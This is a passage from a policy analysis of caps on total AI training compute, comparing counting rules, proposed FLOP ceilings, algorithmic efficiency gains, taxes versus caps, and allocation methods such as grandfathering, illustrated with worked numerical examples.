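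Cloud computing lets companies use chips located in another country. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that many Chinese companies rented computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, after the United States stopped them from ordering advanced chips through foreign affiliates. One supplier, Megaspeed, is a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Under national caps, governments would have to agree whether to count such computing towards Malaysia's, Singapore's or China's allowance.

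An allowance could follow the Montreal Protocol's formula for consumption, which adds imports to production and subtracts exports. A country's use would be the chip-hours its data centres run, plus those its companies rent abroad, minus those its data centres rent to foreigners. If Malaysian data centres ran 100 million chip-hours and rented 80 million of them to Chinese companies, 20 million would count towards Malaysia's allowance and 80 million towards China's. A count by location would assign all 100 million to Malaysia, so Chinese developers could avoid China's cap by renting there.

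A cloud company knows how long a customer used its chips, but not necessarily what for. A cap on all chip-hours would not require that information, but it would also restrict the running of finished models. A cap on development alone would require somebody to classify the work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies record and classify their own compute use and that an independent auditor check the result. A company would log each job with its user, type of chip and chip-hours, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs using a mixture of AI and human judgement. In an illustrative disclosure, research to make models more capable takes 64 per cent of compute, serving customers takes 19 per cent, and 7 per cent is idle. Larsen and Dean designed the log for a compute-share rule, but a total cap could use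 the same records.

They count any computing that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, and they concede that there are many edge cases. Idle time is another problem. Spare chips and newly installed racks do no work, so a company could hide training by reporting busy chips as idle. A cap on every hour a chip is available, busy or not, would remove the incentive to do this, much as the Montreal Protocol counts a kilogram of CFC as consumed even if it sits in a warehouse. But it would also make companies use up allowances on broken chips.

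### Counting the operations used in training

A count of training FLOP comes closest to measuring what a training cap is meant to limit. The developer would have to report the count, because nobody else can easily separate training from other work. Lui (2026) writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that training stays within a FLOP limit is arguably harder than checking that chips only run permitted models.

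Exempting the compute used to answer customers' questions most resembles the ozone rules' exemption for feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up in making others. Both exemptions depend on purpose. The same multiplication on the same chip counts toward the allowance only if it helps to train a model. Feedstock use grew unexpectedly, which is a reason to define the exempt uses of compute narrowly.

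The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives one of the fullest sets of counting rules. He defines a model's training compute as the sum of every computation that could have changed the model, including the preparation of its data. If some of the data came from another AI model, he counts that model's training too. He keeps tracing backwards and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. His rules differ from those of the EU's AI Act and of Larsen and Dean in several places.

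| Computation | EU AI Act | Aguirre | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Probably counts | Counts | Counts if it improves capabilities |
| Failed runs | Not mentioned | Do not count if people discard the results | Count |
| Synthetic data | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Unclear | Counts again for each student | Counts once, when it happens |

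Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a very large body of data, is easy to classify as training. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it includes work that is technically inference. The model attempts tasks, which is the inference step, then a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Larsen and Dean log the attempts as inference inside the company and then count them as capabilities work. A rule that covered only the adjustments would leave out the compute used to produce the attempts, and a developer could increase that uncounted compute by producing more attempts for each adjustment.

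Fine-tuning is further training on specially chosen data, usually to adapt a finished model to a task. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found that Executive Order 14110 left unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted it only when the original model already exceeded 10^26 operations. The AI Act's Recital 111 is broader and includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

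Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when its total compute over all rounds exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive the figure from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how a model's error falls with more training. The error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they look for a 2 per cent fall to be 95 per cent sure of a real improvement. If error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, that fall requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up to 15.

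The exemption is practical because no regulator could follow every modified model. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Fine-tuning also typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. But Pistillo and Villalobos cite a case in which further training with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks, so a small amount isn't always harmless.

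The fine-tuning exemption was written for a threshold and would work badly under a total cap. A developer with a 3-unit model could add 0.45 units of fine-tuning without counting it toward the cap. If every developer used its whole exemption, a cap of 6 units would allow 6.9. A small exemption fixed in FLOP would still spare hobbyists and universities, but would not grow with the size of a developer's models.

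Aguirre does not count compute spent on trial models that people have discarded. That makes sense for a limit on how powerful one model may be, because a failed run adds nothing to the model a developer keeps. (Its lessons may help the developer do better next time, but a person decides how to apply them.) In a cap on total compute, the exclusion would be a serious loophole. A developer could train ten models with 1 unit of compute each, keep the best, and report 1 unit instead of 10.

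Synthetic data, which AI models produce for training other models, raises a timing problem. Larsen and Dean keep a separate entry for customer conversations that later go into training. The computation used to serve a customer is exempt, but it becomes part of training if the company trains a model on the conversation a year later. The regulator could count it against the company's allowance at that point, provided the company had recorded how much computation the conversation took.

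### How the count changes for one distilled model

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less training compute. Suppose developer B trained a teacher last year with 3 units of compute. This year B uses 0.05 units to generate training data with the teacher and 0.25 units to train a student on it.

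| Rule | Calculation | Units for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Own training and synthetic data | 0.25 + 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Tenfold adjustment for reuse | 10 × 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Aguirre's rules | 3.00 + 0.05 + 0.25 | 3.30 |

The largest count is about thirteen times the smallest, although B's chips did the same work in every case. The tenfold adjustment is one way to follow Pistillo and Villalobos, who recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model.

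Their evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. One distilled model, Orca, used a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, and another, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of its teacher's. But a distilled model can use less compute without matching its teacher, and several of their other examples compare the sizes of models rather than the compute used to train them. When they compare models at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a saving of 2.5 times. For reinforcement learning that reuses an earlier system, they cite savings of 10 to 15 times for matching that system and only 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. They acknowledge that most of the experiments they cite were not designed to measure such savings. A fixed factor of ten would therefore count too much compute for some distilled models and too little for others.

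Aguirre's rule avoids estimating the saving, but it can't serve as the annual count for a total cap. If B trained ten such students, their counts would total 33 units, or 36 with the teacher's own 3, although the chips had performed only 6 units of work. A total cap needs to count each operation once, in the year a chip performs it, so this year's charge for one student should be 0.30 units. That charge accurately measures use but is a poor guide to the student's capability. A government that also wanted a per-run ceiling would have to keep a second count similar to Aguirre's. Otherwise, developers could build very capable models in a series of small steps.

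The second account would be hard to keep when teacher and student belong to different companies. Suppose newcomer D buys access to B's model and trains a student on its answers. B has good reason to keep its training compute secret, so D may be unable to calculate its own total. D may also deny having used B's model. B records the answers as serving a customer, which a cap on training would not count, so D would need only 0.25 allowances. The Korea Times reports that US companies are already trying to stop Chinese rivals from distilling their models, so under a cap they would have a commercial reason to help a regulator find cases like D's.

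Even a perfect record of training compute would miss what developers can gain by using more compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists methods such as having a model reason at length or try the same question many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Serving millions of customers this way would be expensive, but it may be affordable for a few valuable tasks, such as research.

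Aguirre therefore proposes limiting inference as well as training. Training a model could use at most 10^27 FLOP, and running it could use at most 10^20 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 130,000 H100s. The hardware's owner, whom he calls its custodian, would report the total computation to a government agency.

### Permits weighted by risk

All the units so far treat an operation by a careful developer and one by a careless developer alike. In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published a proposal to change that by Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs are "high-stakes", cap the compute available for all of them together, and issue tradable permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would then inform a risk multiplier for each developer:

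permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier, so the ones here are invented. If B plans a run of 3 units and evaluators give it a multiplier of 1.5 because its security is weak, it needs 4.5 permits. If B improves its security and the evaluators lower the multiplier to 1.2, it needs 3.6. At a billion dollars per permit, the improvement saves B 900 million dollars on permits. The strongest point in the proposal's favour is that it rewards safety spending in this way, which an unweighted cap would not do.

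The cap would then limit weighted compute instead of FLOP, as the Montreal Protocol limited weighted tonnes. With 6 permits, developers could use 4 units of compute if every multiplier were 1.5 and 7.5 units if every multiplier were 0.8. If evaluators became more lenient over time, the amount of training would rise even if no one raised the cap.

The ozone weights were harder for companies to influence than a risk multiplier would be, because disputing a weight meant arguing with atmospheric chemists about a property of the molecule, while a risk multiplier is a judgement about a particular company. B could spend its 900 million dollars on better security, but part of the money could also go to lawyers, practising for the evaluation or lobbying for a different test. A few broad risk classes would give companies less to dispute, though a company just above a boundary would have more to gain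 from disputing its class.

The regulator would also have to choose when to set the multiplier. A developer needs its permits before training, when there is no model to evaluate and the developer can only promise the deployment safeguards that Christoph wants to reward. The regulator could base the multiplier on the company's record and correct it later. But if B trained with 3.6 permits and the evaluators then set the multiplier at 1.5, B would be 0.9 permits short for compute it had already used.

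Christoph compares the multiplier to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and accepts that those rules involve the same trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. He warns against taking the comparison with carbon too far, because "compute is not harm", and sees permits as one layer among other rules. The European carbon market took years to calibrate after governments initially issued too many permits. For compute, he names three further problems: deciding which runs are high-stakes, stopping developers from splitting their work into pieces below the threshold, and keeping monitoring from becoming government surveillance of private research. Risk weights make the surveillance problem worse, because a regulator who sets them has to know what a company is building and how well the company protects it, as well as how many operations it used.

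## How large the total is and how it changes

A regulator setting a total cap on training compute would have no agreed figure to start from. The best-known numbers apply to a single training run, and any figure would go out of date quickly as algorithms improve.

### The ceilings proposed so far

The lowest of the four ceilings that *How to Catch a GPU* collects comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The other three ceilings come from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

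| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Prohibited speed (FLOP/s) | Largest legal runs per year on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None given | 1,250 |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 | None given | None given | 125 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 1 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 1 |

(The last column ignores the speed limits. It rates an H100 at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the MIRI draft's figure, which is higher than CSET's, and assumes that the chips work all year at 40 per cent utilisation. That comes to about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP.)

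At that speed, a 150-day run on the 100,000 chips would take about 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP. MIRI's ceiling is about 1/500 of that figure, and a ceiling of 10^27 is about twice it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would grow from 5.1 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in about five months. The two higher ceilings would therefore stop growth soon, and the two lower ones would forbid runs as large as some that companies already carry out.

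Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a ceiling that is too high far worse than one that is too low. Their figure is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. They expect models below the ceiling to be safe with the algorithms of that time, but wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

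The ceiling also fits the draft's rule that anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, worth about half a million dollars, without monitoring. At their rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could exceed the ceiling only very slowly.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and anyone could download many of them. Because a treaty could not take these models back, the draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP per run, a tenth of what it allows for a new model.

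Earlier proposals ranged even more widely. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, most of which would trigger oversight instead of a ban. One proposal they reviewed, by Bilge, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The lowest threshold, 10^21 FLOP, comes from a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil. Within two years, Miotti had co-written *A Narrow Path*, which requires a licence only from 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times higher. These figures are judgements about risk, so they can change considerably even when the same person proposes them.

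### Why a ceiling on each run is not a total

Scher and colleagues cite two nuclear treaties that show the difference between limiting each item and limiting the total. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no underground test should exceed 150 kilotons, which limited the size of each explosion but not the number. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads in total. A per-run compute ceiling works like the test limit, since it limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. The 2023 proposal by Miotti and Wasil has "Global Compute Cap" in its title, but its threshold applies to each model separately.

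The total compute available under a ceiling depends on how many chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these were all H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, enough for 250,000 runs at MIRI's ceiling or 250 runs at 10^27 FLOP.

A developer cannot simply combine 1,250 small models into a large one, but it can use small runs to test ideas, build specialised models or find the best training settings. To prevent some of this, the MIRI draft counts a large-scale search for the best settings as a training run. Inspectors would also have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP and check that it uses only permitted techniques. Developers could still carry out as many approved runs as their chips allowed.

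A speed limit on each cluster doesn't set a total either, because a company with ten clusters could do ten times as much training as a company with one. A cluster held to 10^19 FLOP/s, the limit in *A Narrow Path*, would need a little over three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would matter more than the ceiling for a run on one such cluster.

The regulator could turn a ceiling into a total by deciding how many full-size runs to allow each year and adding some compute for experiments. Six runs of 10^26 FLOP, for example, would need a cap of at least 6 units. The regulator could also follow the ozone treaty and set the total as a percentage of past use. For CFCs, a freeze at an earlier level was a modest cut, because US production of the main ones was growing by 11 to 14 per cent a year just before the treaty. But if total training compute grew as fast as the largest runs, after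 one year a freeze would leave developers with a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have used, and after three years with less than 1 per cent.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If developers may use C operations a year, and efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

effective compute = C × g^t

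After three years, a flat cap allows 27 times as much effective compute if g = 3, and 216 times as much if g = 6, for the same number of operations. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by g every year, which means cutting it by a fraction of 1 − 1/g. The table shows how a cap of 6 units (6 × 10^26 FLOP) would shrink.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after three years under a flat cap | Yearly cut needed to hold it constant | What is left of 6 units after three years |
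|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 times | 50% | 0.75 |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 67% | 0.22 |
| 3.5-fold | 43 times | 71% | 0.14 |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 83% | 0.03 |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times | 90% | 0.006 |

Current estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a gain of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. Scher and colleagues use 3, taken from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 and notes that this agrees with Ho and colleagues.

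*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check. It looks for models that match an earlier model's abilities with less compute than any model before them, and calculates the factor by which the required compute fell per year. The results range from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because so few models are suitable, so a tenfold yearly gain is a possibility to plan for rather than the best estimate.

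The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimate of 22,000-fold progress over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with the gain from the same innovations in small runs. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. If smaller runs gain less efficiency, a very strict cap would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. But even MIRI's ceiling is a hundred million times higher than 10^16 FLOP, so the finding is only weak evidence of how quickly a realistic cap would weaken.

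Progress is also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measures at 2023 compute levels (on a logarithmic scale) to the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A cap that fell by two thirds every year would be too strict in years of slow progress and too loose after a discovery like the transformer.

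A regulator could not safely fix the cuts ten years ahead, as the first ozone schedule did. If it planned for threefold gains a year and the true rate were sixfold, effective compute would be eight times the intended level after three years. If the true rate were twofold, it would be 30 per cent of that level.

Frequent revision would limit these errors. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least once a year. Heim and Koessler suggest revising reporting thresholds as often as every couple of months. If gains are threefold a year, effective compute triples between annual revisions but rises by only 20 per cent in two months. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could block a permanent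 cut.

If a regulator keeps lowering a cap, at some point it will no longer be able to find the people who ignore it. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding it, but that smaller sites quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Yet 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four weeks.

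### Whether a cap speeds up efficiency research

Critics of compute limits worry that scarcity would make developers work harder on efficiency. If an allowance costs $1 billion, an algorithm that saves half an allowance saves a developer $500 million each time it is used. Developers already have a reason to save on chips and electricity, but a cap would strengthen that incentive and prevent them from buying more compute instead.

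The cap would fail completely only if scarcity made efficiency improve much faster. Suppose that without a cap, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 3,375-fold in three years. A flat cap reduces the three-year figure to 27-fold. If scarcity raised the efficiency gain from threefold to fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 64-fold in three years, more than twice what the regulator had expected but only about 2 per cent of the uncapped figure. Efficiency would have to improve 15-fold a year to cancel the cap.

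The objection is stronger if the cap is temporary. If companies kept buying chips as before while the cap lasted, they would have 125 times as much compute when it ended. Together with the faster efficiency gains, that would be 8,000 times the original effective compute, more than twice what they would have had without a cap. AI Futures Project calls such unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement broke down.

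A cap could also slow efficiency research, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this possibility, measuring an AI system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks the system can complete. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, because algorithmic progress slows too. As a partial check, the paper compares AI models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that the time horizon rises with training compute in nearly the same way in both.

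That check supports the link between compute and capability, but not the claim that less compute means slower progress in algorithms. If the claim held, a flat cap would stop progress altogether, which is hard to believe. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that researchers could have developed many past innovations with far less compute than frontier models use, which is evidence against the claim. A cap would probably slow research that depends on large experiments and encourage research that does not, but there is no good evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

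Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms as well as compute, rather than rely on scarce compute to slow that research, because limiting only compute would let AI capabilities improve through better algorithms. Their draft lets medium-sized training runs use only techniques on an approved list. They think restricting research is feasible partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. They acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Without them, a cap on total compute would have to keep falling.

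### Limiting a share instead of an amount

AI Futures Project's compute-share rule divides a frontier company's compute by use instead of setting a total. At least 70 per cent would go to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group worked on its proposals for most of a week and describes them as tentative.

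Further conditions would keep companies from using customers' compute to improve models. Companies would agree not to buy data generated by outside AI systems, and not to train on customers' data or anything they retain from serving customers. Otherwise, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, count that work as customer service and then buy the data back. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that the reported use is genuine.

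The safety share would begin at about 5 per cent, low enough that little would be lost if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. The code that companies publish could leave out details such as a model's architecture. Once auditors were satisfied that the rule was producing safety research without too much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the minimum to about 25 per cent. It would also measure how capable the companies' models were, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast. Setting the minimum share for customers at 100 per cent would turn the rule into a pause.

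AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its forecasting model. It assumed that the rule begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It also assumed that companies use the whole 5 per cent for capabilities, and that safety research accidentally contributes as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent would. The estimate is therefore effectively for a rule that leaves 10 per cent for capabilities. Progress is slower in the projection, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels.

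The group regards this as a serious weakness. It would rather slow down later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Extra time at lower levels is still useful if companies cannot protect their models, because rivals then have only weaker models to steal or copy. All of this comes from a forecast based on the group's own assumptions about how AI research speeds up, and nobody has tried the rule in practice.

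A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy chips, so, like a flat cap, it would need regular tightening. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute, so a 5 per cent limit would cut it to about one thirteenth. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 5 per cent of it would equal the original amount after three years and eight months. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, capabilities research would regain its original effective compute after about 17 months.

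The advantage is that no official has to divide a total among developers, so no developer can gain by lobbying for part of another's share. Developers A, B and C, whose chips can perform 10, 6 and 4 units of work a year, may use 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 units for capabilities. But these amounts are proportional to each company's chip capacity, so the rule preserves existing positions, much as grandfathering does. It also lets A extend its lead by buying more chips, which a fixed allowance would not.

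To match A's 0.5 units under the rule, a newcomer would need as many chips as A and enough customers to keep 70 per cent of them busy. The rule covers only frontier companies, so the newcomer would not be bound by it at first and could grow, but it would have to cut its own research sharply once it reached the frontier.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing applications or making further automation safer. This would avoid restricting companies before there was a clear reason to, but it depends on recognising in time that a threshold has been crossed.

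### Fixing the quantity or the price

A government could also tax training compute and let each developer decide how much to use. Sammet and Wale proposed something similar for an AI governance hackathon. Their tax equals a model's number of parameters times the amount of training data times a fixed rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so this is close to a tax on compute. At the rate in their example, the tax on ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data, would have been a billion dollars, which they put at 200 times the cost of the training run.

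They prefer a tax that rises in proportion to a model's size over one that rises steeply around a size thought to be dangerous. Suppose the tax on a dangerous model is a trillion dollars, and developers then find a way to reach the same capability with half the parameters. A proportional tax would fall to 500 billion dollars, which is still prohibitive, while a steep one might fall by a factor of a million. A proportional tax also gives developers no reason to split their training into smaller pieces.

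The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If a regulator knew exactly what an activity was worth to companies, either could achieve the same result. Otherwise, a cap fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, and a tax does the reverse. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on whether an error in price or an error in quantity does more damage.

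Suppose a regulator expects one more unit of training compute to be worth 12 − q billion dollars to developers, where q is the number of units they already use. When they use 6 units, another is worth 6 billion dollars to them, and the regulator thinks it would also do 6 billion dollars of harm. The regulator can set either a cap of 6 units or a tax of 6 billion dollars per unit. Now suppose every unit turns out to be worth 3 billion dollars more than the regulator expected. Developers still use 6 units under the cap, and the price of an allowance rises to 9 billion dollars, whereas they use 9 units under the tax.

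| Harm from one more unit | Best quantity | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 billion dollars | 9 units | 4.5 billion dollars | 0 |
| 6 billion at 6 units, rising by 2 billion with each further unit | 7 units | 1.5 billion dollars | 6 billion dollars |

In general, with straight lines like these and an error unrelated to the harm, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is:

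σ² × (b − h) / 2b²

In this formula, b is how fast the value of each additional unit falls, h is how fast the harm from each additional unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value. In the example, b is 1 and σ² is 9, so the tax is better than the cap by 4.5 billion dollars when h is 0 and worse by the same amount when h is 2. A cap is better than a tax only when harm rises steeply.

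Whether harm from AI training rises steeply depends on the kind of harm. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal argued that a carbon tax works because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one. In AI, the first company to train a more powerful model adds much more risk than companies that train similar models later. If some level of capability is catastrophic, harm rises very steeply near it, and Weitzman's argument favours a limit on quantity, but that limit would apply to each training run, not to the total. The case for a total cap is stronger if the concern is the overall pace of research, but harm may then rise more gradually, which makes a tax more attractive.

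How much developers would pay is also very uncertain. A company that believes the first to build a much more capable AI will dominate the market might pay almost any tax, and the tax would then raise a lot of money without slowing anyone down. Under a cap, the same belief would raise the price of allowances but not the amount of training.

A tax solves the problem of dividing the total, since newcomers and incumbents pay the same rate and nobody receives a valuable allowance for free. Sammet and Wale acknowledge that companies that trained large models before the tax began still keep some advantage, because the government cannot tax those models retroactively.

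Better algorithms would also weaken a tax. If they triple the useful work done per operation each year, the tax per operation has to triple each year to keep the price of effective compute the same. A tax of 6 billion dollars per unit would have to reach 162 billion after three years, or about 1.3 trillion if the yearly gains were sixfold.

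## Ways of dividing the total among developers

Suppose developers A, B, C and D used 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of training compute last year, 100 in all, and E is a newcomer that used none. (One unit here is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the unit in the earlier examples.) The regulator sets this year's cap at 80 units, and each developer's share depends on the allocation rule.

| Developer | Used last year | Grandfathering | Grandfathering with 10% reserve | Output benchmark | Auction | Equal shares | Safety record |
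|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 28.8 | 24 | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 21.6 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 16 | 14.4 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 8 | 7.2 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

The columns for the output benchmark, the auction and the safety record use additional invented facts about the five companies. If an allowance for one unit sells for $100 million, grandfathering gives company A allowances worth $1.6 billion a year more than equal shares would.

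### Grandfathering

Grandfathering ties free allowances to past use:

allowance = cap × own baseline / total baseline

A gets 80 × 40/100 = 32 units, and every incumbent faces the same 20 per cent reduction. With an entrant reserve of 10 per cent, the regulator first sets aside 8 units for E and then divides the remaining 72 units using the same formula.

A cannot gain by splitting into two companies, because their baselines would still add up to 40. But it can exploit the reserve by setting up a subsidiary that counts as a newcomer. If the subsidiary and E share the reserve equally, A and its subsidiary together get 28.8 + 4 = 32.8 units, slightly more than A would have had without a reserve.

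Grandfathering also penalises developers that held back in the baseline year. Suppose B would have used 45 units but stopped training for some months to investigate a dangerous model, and so used only 30. With 45 units it would have received 31.3 allowances instead of 24, so because of the pause it gets 7.3 fewer allowances in every year of the scheme. One of the five criteria for AI rules in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. Grandfathering from a single year would not meet this criterion. The regulator could reduce the problem by letting each developer use its highest year out of three as the baseline, although this would also help a company that had one unusually large run.

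### Training more to raise a baseline

If developers know in advance which year will be the baseline, they can train more in that year to get more allowances later. Call the cap K, the developer's own baseline b, and the total baseline B. The other developers' use is R = B − b, which the developer cannot change, so its allowance is:

K × b / (b + R)

The derivative with respect to b gives the extra allowance from one more unit of training:

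K × R / (b + R)² = K(B − b) / B²

This is 80 × 90 / 100² = 0.72 units for D in every year of the scheme, 0.64 for C, 0.56 for B and 0.48 for A. Larger developers gain less because extra training also raises the total baseline, which reduces the value of the baseline they already have. E would gain the most, about 0.8 units, so an announced baseline year would also attract companies that had not planned to train anything.

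At 40 per cent utilisation, one unit takes about 9.2 million hours on an H100 chip, which would cost 18 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour. If the scheme lasts ten years and the price of an allowance stays at 100 million dollars, D's extra unit earns it allowances worth 720 million dollars, so D would profit from running it even if it never used the resulting model.

A falling cap weakens the incentive. If the regulator cut the cap by two thirds every year to offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the extra unit would bring D only about 1.08 units over the ten years, instead of 7.2. Each allowance might sell for more, but prices would have to be much higher to restore the original gain.

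If D alone doubled its training to 20 units, its allowance would rise from 8 to 14.5, and those of A, B and C would shrink. If all four doubled their training, every share would stay the same, and the extra spending would gain them no allowance. But any developer that held back while the others trained more would lose part of its allowance. Such a race would also work against a government that wants to slow AI development, since some of the extra runs would produce more capable models just before the cap began.

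The calculation changes if the regulator fixes a percentage instead of a total. Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives the grandfathering formula this way, as a company's historical level times a scaling factor below 1. With a factor of 0.8, the five developers get the same allowances as before. But one more unit of baseline now gives any of them 0.8 more units and raises the total to 80.8, which loosens the cap. No other developer loses allowances, so competitors have less reason to object to an inflated baseline.

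### Past, future and rolling baselines

A baseline year that has already ended, as 1986 had for the CFC quotas, removes the incentive to train more. But it requires records from before companies had to keep them, and developers could exaggerate their past use. Larsen and Dean concede that companies could cheat their basic method of auditing compute use, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If A overstated its baseline by that much, it would receive 33.1 units instead of 32, and the extra 1.1 would be worth over 100 million dollars a year.

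Past baselines also go out of date quickly in AI. If the regulator used figures from two years ago, a company that had grown from nothing to the frontier since then would get no allowances. And a past baseline prevents manipulation only if companies didn't expect it. Once they expect a cap, they could inflate their compute use in case the current year becomes the baseline.

Announcing a future baseline year gives the regulator time to set up proper measurement and gives all developers the same notice, but it also encourages them to train more that year to gain a larger share. The regulator could discourage this by applying a temporary limit to the baseline year, for example by ignoring any use more than 10 per cent above the previous year's. Any training D did beyond 11 units would then not increase its share. However, the regulator would again need records from the earlier year.

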